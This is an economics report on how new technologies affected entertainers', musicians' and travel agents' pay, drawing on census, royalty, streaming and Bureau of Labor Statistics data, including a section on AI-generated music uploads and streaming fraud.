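Television stations mostly hired people who were already successful. Koenig linked 59 of the television stars of 1949 to their 1940 census records and found that about 60 percent had been in the top tenth of earners, while fewer than 5 percent had been in the bottom tenth. Entertainers moving to cities with stations could explain at most a quarter of television's effect on top pay.

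This fits Rosen's theory but doesn't exclude Adler's, because high pay in 1939 could have reflected popularity as easily as talent.

A larger audience alone did little to raise top incomes among entertainers. These incomes hardly grew in places with one station and rose sharply in places with several, although the estimate for places with several is imprecise. Where the FCC blocked a planned second station, top incomes followed the same pattern as in other single-station markets. A station with no competitor bidding for entertainers could apparently keep most of the extra revenue.

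In the early draft, Koenig estimated that television roughly doubled the potential revenue of the largest shows, while top performers' pay rose by only about 0.22 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue. At that rate, doubling a show's revenue would raise the star's pay by about 16 percent and cut the star's share of that revenue by more than 40 percent. Koenig left this analysis out of the later version, and it relies partly on estimated prices, so it deserves less weight. But it suggests that the superstar model overstates stars' pay by assuming that employers compete fully for them.

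### The missing wage bill

Koenig's results don't show whether entertainers as a group earned more or less, because the top earners' share can rise in either case. Suppose the top 1 percent in a city with a station began with 10 percent of entertainers' income. A 57 percent rise in that share would bring it to 15.7 percent. Entertainers' total income would have grown by about 7 percent if everyone outside the top 1 percent earned the same as before, and shrunk by about 7 percent if their combined income fell by 13 percent.

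Entertainers' total wages probably fell in towns that could watch television but not film it. Employment there fell by 13 percent, so the remaining entertainers' mean earnings would have had to rise by 15 percent to keep total wages unchanged, and the new stars worked elsewhere. Whether total wages fell nationally depends on how much the stars' gains offset these losses. The census data cover only wages, so they omit the business income of self-employed performers.

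The data also don't track the people who left. Some may have found better-paid work, and others may have earned much less or nothing. There are better records of what happened to performers displaced by an earlier technology.

### Cinema musicians and sound film

Cinema owners had a strong financial reason to replace silent-film musicians with synchronised sound. Local 802 AFM, the New York musicians' union, puts the cost of sound equipment at $9,000 to $15,000, compared with nearly $50,000 a year for a 15-piece orchestra.

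The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used payments to a union fund to measure the losses. Working musicians owed the fund 2 percent of their income. The number of theatre musicians who paid fell by about half, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 in 1930–31. Over the two years to January 1931, the number of cinemas with sound equipment rose from 1,300 to 13,128. The Depression began in the same period and hurt live variety shows as well, so sound film may not account for the whole fall.

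The most visible employers changed least, so they were a poor guide to the trade as a whole. Grand cinemas such as the Roxy in New York kept orchestras of 50 to 75 players for their concerts and stage shows, while ordinary cinemas dismissed the one to seven musicians they had each employed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) then studied Washington, D.C., where it believed the Depression had been milder and every cinema had installed sound. Permanent jobs for cinema musicians fell from 193 to 72. The city's cinemas were segregated, and those for Black audiences lost 21 of their 23 musicians. The Bureau also looked into what had happened to 101 displaced white musicians.

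| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work in another field | 21 |
| No job | 22 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Only 11 were known to have found full-time work in music, although some of those who left the city may have done so too. Nine of the 22 without a job had no family member to support them.

Here the wage bill almost certainly fell, because the 72 remaining jobs would have had to pay 2.7 times as much on average to keep it level. Radio made up a little of the loss. In 1931 one local station paid its musicians a combined average of $4,416 a month, about an eighth of what the 100 musicians who lost permanent jobs in white cinemas would have earned at $80 a week, the usual rate in the city's largest cinemas.

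Other people did gain from sound film. Projectionists' assistants in Washington went from about $15 a week to at least $40 when they became full operators. *Talkie Victims*, a 1930 report in the Auckland Star, said that just 400 studio musicians supplied music for films and records across the United States. Songwriters could reach every cinema in the country, and the film history *The Birth of the Talkies* records that George and Ira Gershwin accepted a $100,000 contract from Fox in 1929. The Washington figures have no comparison group like Koenig's, but they show how a technology can enrich a few creators while most of the performers it displaces fail to find full-time work in their trade.

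### Copying a performance and making one

Television and sound film carried human performances to more people, but software that composes a song or draws a picture can replace the performance itself, so it could affect top pay differently. The superstar model holds talent fixed. If software lets weak performers produce good work, it could narrow the differences in quality that superstar pay depends on, while the extra supply lowers the prices all performers can charge. The top earners' share of pay could then fall along with the total wage bill.

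The top share could also rise if listeners faced with far more songs stay with artists they already know, as Adler's theory suggests. The outcome probably depends largely on whether audiences accept generated work as a substitute for the best human work, and the television study can't show whether they will.

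## Industry accounts and musicians' earnings in recorded music

Recording made a performance cheap to copy, and from the late 1990s the internet made the copies almost free. Record companies publish detailed accounts, so the industry's revenue since then is fairly easy to trace, but musicians' pay is harder because many musicians are self-employed and combine several kinds of work. People arguing about music therefore often use revenue as a stand-in for pay, although the two have moved differently.

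### Revenue since the CD peak

In 1999 listeners bought nearly all their recorded music on discs and tapes. Worldwide revenue from recorded music that year was $22.3 billion, according to *Global Music Report 2026*, the annual report of IFPI, the record companies' international trade body. File sharing then let people copy songs without paying, and paid downloads replaced only part of the lost sales. Revenue fell to $13.1 billion by 2014. It has grown every year since, reaching $31.7 billion in 2025, including $22 billion from streaming.

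Revenue in the United States followed a similar path, peaking at $14.6 billion in 1999, according to the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) in its *2021 Year-End Music Industry Revenue Report* (2022). It halved within a decade as file sharing spread (Stereophile, *Won't Get Fooled Again*). Revenue recovered to $7.7 billion in 2016, the first year streaming supplied more than half of the total (Fortune, 2017), and had reached $17.7 billion by 2024 (Bass, *2024 Year-End Revenue Report*, 2025).

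The table converts these amounts to 2025 dollars using the US price index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*.

| | Revenue at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1999 | $22.3 billion | $43.1 billion |
| World, 2014 | $13.1 billion | $17.8 billion |
| World, 2025 | $31.7 billion | $31.7 billion |
| United States, 1999 | $14.6 billion | $28.2 billion |
| United States, 2016 | $7.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
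| United States, 2024 | $17.7 billion | $18.2 billion |

World recorded music revenue was 42 percent higher in 2025 than in 1999, but about 26 percent lower after adjusting for inflation. US revenue in 2024 was 21 percent above its 1999 peak, but about 36 percent below it after adjusting for inflation. A record company can therefore truthfully announce its highest nominal revenue ever while earning far less in real terms than it did in the CD era. The world comparison is less precise than the US one because inflation differed between countries and IFPI recalculates past years at 2025 exchange rates.

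The newest US figures can't be compared directly with those published earlier, because RIAA used to report what customers paid at retail prices and now reports wholesale value, which leaves out the retailer's or platform's margin. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Music Revenue Report '25* (2026) gives wholesale revenue of $11.5 billion for 2025, up 3.1 percent from $11.2 billion in 2024. The $17.7 billion reported for 2024 is the retail figure. Consumer prices rose 2.6 percent, so the real gain in wholesale revenue was about half a percent.

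Growth then picked up in the first half of 2026, when US wholesale revenue rose 6.9 percent to almost $6 billion, according to RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report '26* (2026). CD revenue rose 59 percent and vinyl revenue 18 percent. Physical formats accounted for about an eighth of total revenue but nearly 40 percent of the increase.

### How streaming money reaches a musician

A streaming service keeps part of what subscribers and advertisers pay and passes the rest to the owners of two kinds of rights. One covers the recording, which usually belongs to a record company or to an artist who releases music independently. The other covers the song's melody and words, and a publisher usually manages those rights for the songwriter.

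Spotify divides its royalty pool among rights holders by their share of all listening, a method known as pro-rata payment, according to AwesomeiTV's *Spotify Loud & Clear 2026*. It therefore has no fixed price per stream. If a pool of $1 million covers 1 billion streams, each stream pays $0.001, and a musician's recording with 10 million streams generates $10,000. If total streams grow to 1.25 billion while the pool stays at $1 million, each stream pays $0.0008, or 20 percent less. The recording's 10 million streams then generate $8,000, and it would need 12.5 million to generate $10,000.

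In practice the pool grows too. If it grew by 7.7 percent, as world streaming revenue did in 2025, the same rise in streams would cut the rate by about 14 percent. The rate can fall just because subscribers play more music for the same fee, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean that musicians earn less. But a musician whose audience grows more slowly than total listening receives a shrinking share of the pool. Musicians compete with old recordings as well as new ones, according to York University's *CMA Releases Report on Music Streaming Market*, because streaming keeps the whole back catalogue available.

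Under user-centric payment, each subscriber's money would go only to the artists that subscriber plays. Suppose two people each pay $10 a month, of which the platform passes on $7. One plays a pop star 900 times and the other plays a folk singer 100 times. Pro-rata payment pools the $14 and divides it by plays, so the star's rights holders get $12.60 and the folk singer's get $1.40. Under user-centric payment, each would get $7. The total is $14 either way, so the change would only redistribute money. It would favour artists whose fans play relatively little music, including some who are already famous.

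A performer's share depends on the contract. In a study for the UK's Intellectual Property Office (2021), researchers calculated from published trade revenues that a million UK streams bring recording rights holders about £6,000. Industry sources put the figure at £4,000 to £5,000, and one musician's accounts suggested about £3,500. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that major record companies paid artists an average royalty of 23.3 percent in 2021. At that rate, an artist would receive roughly £930 to £1,165 of the £4,000 to £5,000. The CMA similarly estimated that an artist earns about £12,000 from 12 million streams, or about £1,000 per million. Fewer than 1 percent of artists reach 12 million streams in a year. Members of a four-piece band that did so would receive about £3,000 each if they split the money equally.

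An artist who releases music independently keeps most of the recording money after paying a distributor, and so needs perhaps a quarter as many streams as a signed artist to earn the same income. Record companies reply that they find audiences artists could not reach alone, and that they lose money on most of the artists they back. WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* gives the industry's figures of $8.1 billion spent on artists and marketing in 2023 and commercial success for only one or two artists in ten.

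### Musicians' total income from recordings

The Intellectual Property Office study estimates something close to a wage bill for recorded music by applying average royalty rates to UK revenue from physical sales, downloads and streaming. The table gives these estimates at 2019 prices.

| | 2000 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featured artists and studio producers | £348 million | £205 million | −41% |
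| Composers and lyricists | £187 million | £150 million | −20% |
| Record companies | £1,360 million | £670 million | −51% |
| Music publishers | £60 million | £50 million | −17% |

Together, the artists, producers and songwriters lost about a third of their real income from these sources. Yet their share of the money rose from about 27 to 33 percent, because record companies lost even more. The British averages are therefore inconsistent with complaints that labels take a growing share of streaming income. The CMA likewise found that the average major-label royalty rose from 19.7 percent in 2012 to 23.3 percent in 2021, and publishing's share of revenue from 8 to 15 percent. But record companies no longer press and ship most of what they sell, so they have fewer costs, and their profits may have held up better than their revenue.

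The result depends on the starting year. On a broader measure that adds income from radio, public performance and licensing, performers and producers received £300 million in 2008, £238 million in 2012 and £296 million in 2019, all at 2019 prices. Songwriters' income on the equivalent measure rose 11 percent between 2008 and 2019. Much of the CD era's revenue had already gone by 2008, so comparisons that start in that year overstate how far streaming restored musicians' recording income.

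These totals are based on average contract terms, and some groups did worse than average. Musicians on old contracts may still receive low royalty rates. Session players, whom producers hire to play on other people's recordings, earn part of their income when radio stations and public venues play those recordings, and they could lose that income if listeners switch from radio to streaming. Hits now often have more co-writers, so each songwriter's income can shrink even if the song earns as much as before.

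### The gains of the most popular artists

Concerts are performers' main source of income, according to *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005), and concert revenue has become far more concentrated. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1 percent of performers took 26 percent of it in 1982. By 2017, their share had risen to 60 percent, according to Littlewood's (2020) review of Krueger's later book on the subject. The top 5 percent took 85 percent, according to *Scaling peaks* in Outlook Business, which appears to be an extract from that book.

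Most of this change happened before streaming existed, so streaming can't be the main cause. Econlib (2007) quotes Connolly and Krueger's figure of 56 percent for 2003, so 30 of the 34 points of increase came in the first 21 years. Krueger (2018) put the share at 40 percent as early as 1987, although that figure covers concerts worldwide and may not be strictly comparable with the one for 1982. File sharing isn't a good explanation either, since it became popular only around 1999.

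The Econlib post cautioned that small gigs may be missing from the total, which would make the top performers' share look too large. It added that many of the biggest acts dated from the baby boomers' teenage years, including those behind 10 of the top 15 tours of 2002, so the concentration might partly reflect one generation's spending.

The top 1 percent's share could also appear to rise because the data cover different performers. Suppose a database lists 1,000 acts, and the top ten take half the money. If it adds 1,000 bar bands with tiny takings, the top 1 percent becomes the top 20 acts, and its share rises although nobody's income has changed. This is unlikely to account for most of a rise from 26 to 60 percent, but it makes the exact size of the increase uncertain.

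The share of concert revenue going to performers outside the top 1 percent fell from 74 to 40 percent. Their combined revenue could have stayed the same only if total concert revenue grew by 85 percent in real terms. It may well have grown that much, because ticket prices had risen by about 400 percent since the early 1980s and prices in general by about 150 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Rock Music, Technology, and the Top 1%* (2013). Tickets therefore roughly doubled in price in real terms. If audiences bought as many as before, the other 99 percent would have kept their combined revenue. Each performer's earnings would still depend on how many performers shared that revenue and how much of it went to promoters, crew and travel.

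Streaming is concentrated too, but there is little sign that it became more so as it grew. The top 1 percent of tracks took between 75 and 80 percent of UK streams in every year from 2016 to 2020, according to the Intellectual Property Office. The University of Leeds' *Music streaming 'dominated by top artists'* reports that the top 1 percent of artists also took up to 80 percent. In October 2020, 1,723 UK creators, or about 0.4 percent, reached a million streams, according to ArtsProfessional's report on the study. The researchers estimated that fewer than 800 earned a living from streaming.

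Spotify's own figures look much more encouraging. The table uses counts from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10m each from Spotify last year*.

| Annual Spotify royalties | Artists, 2017 | Artists, 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 | 3.3 |
| More than $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 | 3.5 |
| More than $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 | 3.2 |
| More than $1 million | 460 | 1,540 | 3.3 |

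In 2025, 80 artists each generated more than $10 million on Spotify. Spotify says an artist first passed that level only a decade earlier. It paid out just over $11 billion in total in 2025, so the 1,540 artists who each generated more than $1 million must have accounted for at least about a fifth of that.

The similar growth at each level is evidence against the view that only stars gained from Spotify. But much of that growth reflects a change in how people pay for music. World streaming revenue grew about 3.5 times between 2017 and 2025, roughly as fast as the number of artists at each level, while total recorded-music revenue only doubled. An artist whose fans stopped buying downloads and subscribed to Spotify could move up a level without earning more overall. Inflation also made the levels easier to reach, since $100,000 in 2025 bought about what $76,000 did in 2017.

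The amounts are also royalties before record companies, publishers and other rights holders take their share, so they aren't what musicians are paid. The same applies to the figures for Spotify's preferred example of a less famous musician, its 100,000th-highest-earning artist. Whoever held that rank generated about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025, according to MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally*. An artist at that rank is far from typical, being in the top third of the 303,200 who generated more than $1,000.

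### What ordinary musicians earn

Official statistics miss much of what musicians earn, so researchers have surveyed musicians directly. The survey in the Intellectual Property Office study received more than 700 valid responses about earnings in 2019, before the pandemic closed venues.

Of these musicians, 37 percent had earned £5,000 or less from music that year, nearly half had earned under £10,000, and 62 percent had earned £20,000 or less. The median was therefore between £10,000 and £20,000. Part-time work partly explains these low figures, but full-time musicians often earned little too. Among those with no income from outside music, 43 percent had earned £20,000 or less and 64 percent £30,000 or less.

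Median income varied widely between groups:

| Group | Median reported income, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Signed to a major record company | £51,816 |
| Previously signed to a major | £25,500 |
| Signed to an independent company | £20,250 |
| Releasing their own music | £12,944 |
| Men | £20,160 |
| Women | £13,057 |

The earnings gap between signed and self-releasing musicians doesn't measure what a contract is worth, because record companies increasingly sign artists who already have an audience. Those artists would probably have earned more than most even without a contract.

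Recordings supplied only a small part of the respondents' income. Most of their music income came from playing live and teaching, and many had jobs outside music. Cheaper copies affect these kinds of work differently. One recording can replace another at almost no cost, and a famous act can fill a stadium, but a guitar teacher can take only so many pupils, so teaching probably protects many musicians' incomes. It can also hide a loss, because someone who replaces £4,000 of record royalties with £4,000 of lessons reports the same music income but earns less from performing and has less time for it.

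More recent evidence suggests that streaming still pays most musicians too little to live on. Prey and de Rijk (2026) surveyed about 1,200 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea for *Global musicians face the same ‘streaming paradox’, new study finds*. Most considered streaming essential to their careers, and most said it paid too little. The survey supports the idea that musicians use streaming partly as advertising for other work. But musicians' views on whether the pay is fair don't show whether it has fallen.

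### Poorer musicians or more of them

Cheap recording and distribution brought many more people into the market. The CMA found that the number of artists releasing music doubled from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020. In the Intellectual Property Office survey, 52 percent of musicians usually released their own recordings, which once required money for a studio and a way to get discs into shops. Some of these musicians were happy with an occasional payment.

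The economist Joel Waldfogel argues in *Digital Renaissance* (2018) that listeners benefited when releasing music became cheaper. Nobody can reliably predict which songs people will like, so when releasing music was expensive, record companies turned down some that would have succeeded. Letting many more artists try produces more good music, even if most of them fail. Record companies' success rate of one or two in ten supports the premise that hits are hard to predict. Listeners also pay less. UK streaming prices fell by more than 20 percent in real terms between 2009 and 2021, according to SCL's *CMA will take no further action in music streaming market investigation* (2022), and many services have a free version with advertisements.

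Live music has grown as well. Music Week's *PRS For Music royalty collections increase 8% to £1.2 billion in 2025* reports that PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and publishers, received £101.4 million from live performances in 2025, up 13.2 percent from 2024. A PRS executive said that royalties from pubs, clubs and restaurants had also grown, so stadium shows weren't the only source of the increase. However, these royalties are for the use of songs, and a busy year for venues doesn't necessarily raise performers' fees.

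None of this rules out a fall in the typical musician's earnings, but it suggests a different cause, an influx of low earners. If 200,000 hobbyists who earn almost nothing join 200,000 established artists, the median for the whole group falls to about what the lowest-paid established artist earns.

Average recording income per artist almost certainly fell. UK performers' and producers' income from recordings grew by about 24 percent in real terms between 2012 and 2019. If the number of British artists releasing music doubled over roughly the same period, as the CMA's total count of artists did, the average fell by more than a third. Most of that fall could have occurred because the average now includes newcomers who never expected to make a living from music.

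The best evidence on people who stayed in music comes from their own recollections in the Intellectual Property Office survey. Among respondents who had earned money from music before 2015, 40 percent said their overall income had risen since then, 32 percent said it had fallen and 28 percent said it hadn't changed. Large gains and large losses were about equally common. This counts against a general collapse in income during the main years of streaming's growth. But the survey left out musicians who had given up, people's memories are unreliable, and some who reported a small rise will have been worse off after inflation.

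The loss is clearer for performers who relied on record sales in 2000, because the total money available to them shrank by 41 percent in real terms. There may never have been many such performers. The study found no evidence that recordings had ever given large numbers of musicians a substantial income, even when CD revenue peaked. Existing surveys can't establish whether musicians' median income from all sources has fallen since the 1990s.

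### AI-generated music

Generative AI has made it even easier to release a song, since a person no longer needs to be able to play or sing. The most detailed figures come from the French streaming service Deezer, which has software that detects AI-generated music. In January 2025 it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By that November the number had passed 50,000, or 34 percent of daily deliveries (Deezer, 2025). In June 2026 it reached 90,000, more than half of all new uploads (*Deezer says that 50% of new music being uploaded is AI*, A Journal of Musical Things).

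People rarely listen to AI-generated tracks. They accounted for about 0.5 percent of Deezer's streams in late 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and for 1 to 3 percent in 2026. Many of those streams come from bots that fraudsters use to collect royalties. ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* reports that Deezer classed as many as 85 percent of the streams as fraudulent and paid no royalties on those.

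Under pro-rata payment, an upload that nobody plays costs other musicians nothing. Suppose AI tracks receive 3 percent of the billion streams in the earlier example. If the platform misses the fraud, the AI tracks earn $30,000 of the $1 million pool. If it removes the 85 percent of their streams that are fraudulent, they earn about $4,600, less than half a percent of the pool. The direct loss to other musicians on Deezer is still small, despite the large number of uploads.

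Fraud is profitable under this system because streams played by a bot earn a share of other subscribers' money. In the earlier example with two subscribers, a fraudster could open a third account for $10 and play a generated track 1,000 times. The pool would grow to $21, and the track, with half of all streams, would earn $10.50. Under user-centric payment, it could earn no more than the $7 from the fraudster's own subscription.

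Genuine listening to AI tracks may not stay so low. Their share of streams at least doubled in about half a year, and their audience is small partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Listeners express some preference for human work. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which Deezer commissioned, 69 percent thought that fully AI-generated music should earn lower payouts. But this is weak evidence of what people will play, especially if a platform doesn't label the music.

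In a PRS for Music survey of more than 2,630 members, 79 percent were worried about competition from AI music, five points more than in 2023, and 76 percent thought AI could harm their livelihoods (Harteam Moore, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*, 2026). In a separate study by ISM, a British musicians' association, 73 percent said that unregulated generative AI threatened them (Complete Music Update, *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI*, 2026). These answers reflect what musicians expect and don't measure lost income.

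Streaming data would not show some of the losses musicians fear, because software can also replace music written for advertisements, films and games. Revenue from licensing recordings for these uses is a partial indicator of such losses. It fell 2 percent worldwide in 2025 but rose 18 percent in the United States in the first half of 2026, to $232 million. Because this revenue comes from existing recordings, it could rise even while composers lost commissions for new background music.

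## Employment and pay statistics for travel agents

Travel agents' earnings are easier to study than those of musicians, whose total income researchers have to piece together from royalty accounts and surveys. Most travel agents work for an employer, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published their numbers and pay since the early years of the web. Between 2000 and 2025, the typical agent's pay rose about 7 percent in real terms, but the total wages of employed agents fell by half. These figures for the agents themselves are less encouraging than the a16z newsletter's account of the trade, which notes that average pay at the surviving agencies caught up with the rest of the private sector.

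### What agents sold before the web

In the 1980s and early 1990s, travel agents had terminals connected to the airlines' reservation systems, which their customers lacked. *Airline Ticketing* (2003), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes how American Airlines and IBM developed the best known of these systems, Sabre, and United, TWA and others followed. Airlines first used the systems in their own offices and began offering them to travel agencies in the mid-1970s. An agent could see schedules, fares and free seats on many airlines at once and book immediately, while a traveller without an agent had to telephone each airline in turn.

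Customers usually paid nothing extra for this service. The airline paid a booking fee to the owner of the reservation system and a commission to the agency. By the early 1990s, the commission had settled at 10 percent of the ticket price. Most big airlines relied on agents for about eight in ten passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delta Caps Travel Agent Commissions* (1995).

Travel agents' commission depended on the price of the ticket rather than the work of selling it. In a Travel Weekly interview, Paul Ruden recalls the airlines' complaint that an agent earned 10 percent on a first-class ticket costing thousands of dollars for the same work as selling an ordinary one. In February 1995 Delta limited its commission to $50 on a domestic round trip, and the other large airlines matched it within days. An official inquiry for Congress listed the later cuts in *The Travel Agency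 System Today* (2002). The table applies them to two domestic round trips.

| From | Base commission | On a $400 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $80 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $20 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

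Agents had little power to resist the commission cuts. They sued the airlines under antitrust law and won an $86 million settlement, but they didn't move their business away from the airlines that made the cuts. Delta lost no agency sales after its first cut. TWA restored the old commission for a few months, gained no extra sales and cut it again.

Agencies turned to charging their customers instead. Fewer than 3 percent charged a service fee before 1995, and the inquiry expected 95 percent to do so by 2002. One of its consultants found that customers hardly reacted to fees of up to $25 but would probably resist $40 on a holiday ticket. A $25 fee replaced less than a third of the original commission on the $800 ticket.

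The fee also made agents look expensive just as customers gained another way to book. Airlines began selling tickets on their own websites in 1996, and electronic tickets removed the need to post paper ones. Selling online cost airlines less, so they drew customers there with bonus miles and low fares that agents couldn't sell. GAO calculated that in 2002 a ticket sold through a traditional agency cost an airline $30.66 in commissions, fees and other selling costs, compared with $11.75 on the airline's own site. Between 1999 and 2002, traditional agencies' share of tickets fell from 67 to 46 percent, while the online share rose from 7 to 30 percent.

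Customers took over much of the travel agent's work, unpaid, when they began comparing fares and entering their own names and dates, and software did the rest.

### Half the wage bill, slightly better pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) lists 124,030 employed travel agents, with median pay of $12.09 an hour and mean pay of $26,600 a year. Their total wage bill was therefore $3.30 billion. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 55,110 employed agents in May 2025, with median pay of $24.11 an hour and mean pay of $54,660 a year, so the wage bill was $3.01 billion.

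The wage bill fell 9 percent in nominal terms and 51 percent after inflation. Consumer prices rose about 87 percent over those years on the Minneapolis Fed's index, so the 2000 wage bill was worth about $6.17 billion in 2025 dollars.

The figures for the years between, which show when the change happened, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, the May 2007 and May 2011 editions of the same series, and the Bureau's May 2023 estimates. Pay and wage bills are in 2025 dollars.

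| | Employed agents | Mean annual pay | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124,030 | $49,700 | $6.17 billion |
| 2005 | 88,590 | $50,700 | $4.49 billion |
| 2007 | 85,580 | $50,000 | $4.28 billion |
| 2011 | 67,490 | $51,200 | $3.45 billion |
| 2023 | 58,250 | $52,900 | $3.08 billion |
| 2025 | 55,110 | $54,700 | $3.01 billion |

More than half of the wage loss had occurred by 2005 and about 86 percent by 2011. Two downturns contributed to it, along with online booking. The attacks of September 2001 and that year's recession cut agencies' air ticket sales by 16 percent in twelve months, and a much deeper recession began at the end of 2007. But employment didn't return to its earlier level when travel recovered, which suggests a lasting change in how people book.

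Starting the comparison in 2000 probably understates the loss. Agencies' total airline commissions peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997 and fell to $4.8 billion by 2000, even though agents were selling more air travel than ever. The number of agencies had peaked in 1994. No comparable wage bill is available for those years, so it isn't clear how much the fall in commissions had reduced agents' pay by 2000.

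These wage bills also depend on the Bureau's assumption that everyone works full time. If agents averaged 35 hours a week in both years, each wage bill would be an eighth smaller but the percentage fall would be the same. A change in part-time work between the two years would alter that percentage, but the employer survey doesn't record such changes.

Median pay for travel agents held up better than employment. In the employer survey, median hourly pay in 2025 dollars was $22.61 in 2000, $22.50 in 2007 and $24.11 in 2025, so it was flat while agents were losing their jobs fastest and rose only later. The household survey of full-time employees on FRED shows a larger gain, from $495 a week in 2000 to $1,106 in 2025, or about 19 percent after inflation, nearly all of it after 2019. But this series is missing many years and sometimes jumps implausibly, falling 10 percent in 2006 and rising 22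 percent in 2007, so the employer survey is more reliable.

The typical agent's pay hardly changed relative to that of other workers. In 2000, the median agent earned 96 percent of the median for all US employees, which was about $12.60 an hour based on the number of workers in each pay band in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2000* (2001). In May 2025, the median agent earned 98 percent of the overall median of $24.51. Agents' mean pay fell slightly, from about 81 to 78 percent of the mean for all employees. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the 2000 survey counted everyone in the top pay band as earning exactly $70 an hour, which understated the overall mean.

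This appears to conflict with the newsletter's account of agencies catching up with the private sector, but the two sets of figures cover different people. Ernie Tedeschi's figures, which the newsletter quotes, cover everyone on travel agencies' payrolls. In 2023, agents held only a quarter of the jobs in travel arrangement and reservation services, the wider industry that employs most of them. Other employees include managers, programmers and marketing staff. If an agency dismisses ten agents and hires two software engineers, its average pay rises even though no agent earns more. Such changes in staffing may not explain the whole difference, but average pay at agencies is clearly a poor measure of what agents earn.

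### Why the median held up

Travel agents' median pay rose slightly while more than half the jobs disappeared. One possible explanation is a composition effect, in which low-paid agents were the ones who left. The remaining work may instead have become more expert, as in Autor and Thompson's account of accounting clerks, or richer customers may have wanted more complicated and luxurious trips. The distribution of agents' pay offers a partial test of these explanations. The amounts for 2000 are in 2025 dollars, and the 2025 amounts are from *Travel Agents*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide to the occupation.

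| Annual pay | 2000 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of agents earned less than | $29,700 | $34,610 | +16% |
| Half earned less than | $47,000 | $50,160 | +7% |
| A tenth earned more than | $73,500 | $76,660 | +4% |

Pay rose most at the bottom, as one would expect if badly paid agents left in greater numbers. But they can't have been the only ones to leave. If the 69,000 jobs that disappeared had all been the worst paid, and nobody else's real pay had changed, the median would have risen above $28.60 an hour, rather than to $24.11.

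In 2000 the median travel agent earned $22.61 an hour in 2025 dollars, so about 62,000 agents earned less than that and about 62,000 earned more. A rough interpolation between the 2025 figures suggests that about 23,000 agents now earn less than that amount and about 32,000 earn more. Jobs below the old median therefore fell by about 63 percent and jobs above it by about 48 percent. Part of this modest difference may be due to higher state minimum wages, which raise pay at the bottom even if no one leaves the occupation.

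Some evidence suggests that the work became harder. GAO found that the customers who moved online were mostly holidaymakers with simple itineraries, while companies kept using agents for business trips with frequent changes at short notice. The Bureau's 2007 description of the occupation covered planning and selling transport and accommodation. By 2011 it also included arranging itineraries, selling tour packages and helping to resolve clients' travel problems. This may only be a change in wording, since agents had always done some of these things. The usual entry requirement is still a high school diploma and at least a month of training on the job.

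Any rise in expertise did little to raise travel agents' pay. Accounting clerks lost about a third of their jobs and gained 39 percent in real pay, while travel agents lost more than half of theirs and gained 7 percent at the median. Travel agents' work may not have become much more expert. If it did, competition from experienced agents looking for work may have kept pay down, which seems likely in the years when a third of agents were losing their jobs.

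The argument that luxury travel transformed the occupation comes mostly from the travel trade. *Travelers Are Embracing Human Travel Agents Again* (Pantuso, 2016) reports a luxury network's view that its market had kept growing and that clients were returning to human advisers after mishaps with online bookings. An agency in Austin, Texas, had opened a wine bar where customers could browse destinations on touch screens and then make an appointment with a specialist in an area such as skiing or spas. But pay grew slowest at the top, where it should have grown fastest if this kind of demand had transformed the occupation. The wage bill fell another 13 percent after 2011, when it should have recovered. Luxury travel may still have prevented a worse decline, and the agents who earn most from it may be self-employed and therefore not covered by the employer survey.

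The data rule out the idea that only badly paid agents left, and they show no sign of a luxury boom among employees. They can't separate rising expertise from the loss of low-paid agents, two changes that partly coincide in Autor and Thompson's model. They also can't show whether the agents who stayed earned more than before.

### Online agencies, networks and hosts

Some travel businesses, including online agencies such as Expedia and Booking, did extremely well in the same years. According to Pantuso's article, Priceline (now Booking Holdings) bought the travel search site Kayak for $1.8 billion in 2012. That is about three-quarters of what all employed US travel agents earned in 2011. The money went to the owners of Kayak, whose software let people search without an agent.

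Large traditional agencies prospered too. GAO found that agencies selling more than $50 million of air travel a year were less than 1 percent of all agencies but made almost 60 percent of agency sales. Their combined sales had nearly doubled since 1995, while those of agencies selling under $2 million had fallen by 32 percent. When airlines abolished the base commission, they kept paying bonuses to agencies that sold many tickets, and so did the owners of reservation systems. Small agencies rarely sold enough to qualify. The average reservation system paid US agencies $22 million in 1995 and $233 million in 2002.

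Travel agents' pay has to be measured separately from agencies' sales and revenue. Agencies sold $83.5 billion of air tickets in 2000, but most of that money belonged to the airlines. The agencies kept $4.8 billion in commissions. Employed agents earned $3.3 billion from all kinds of travel, equal to about 4% of the value of the air tickets alone.

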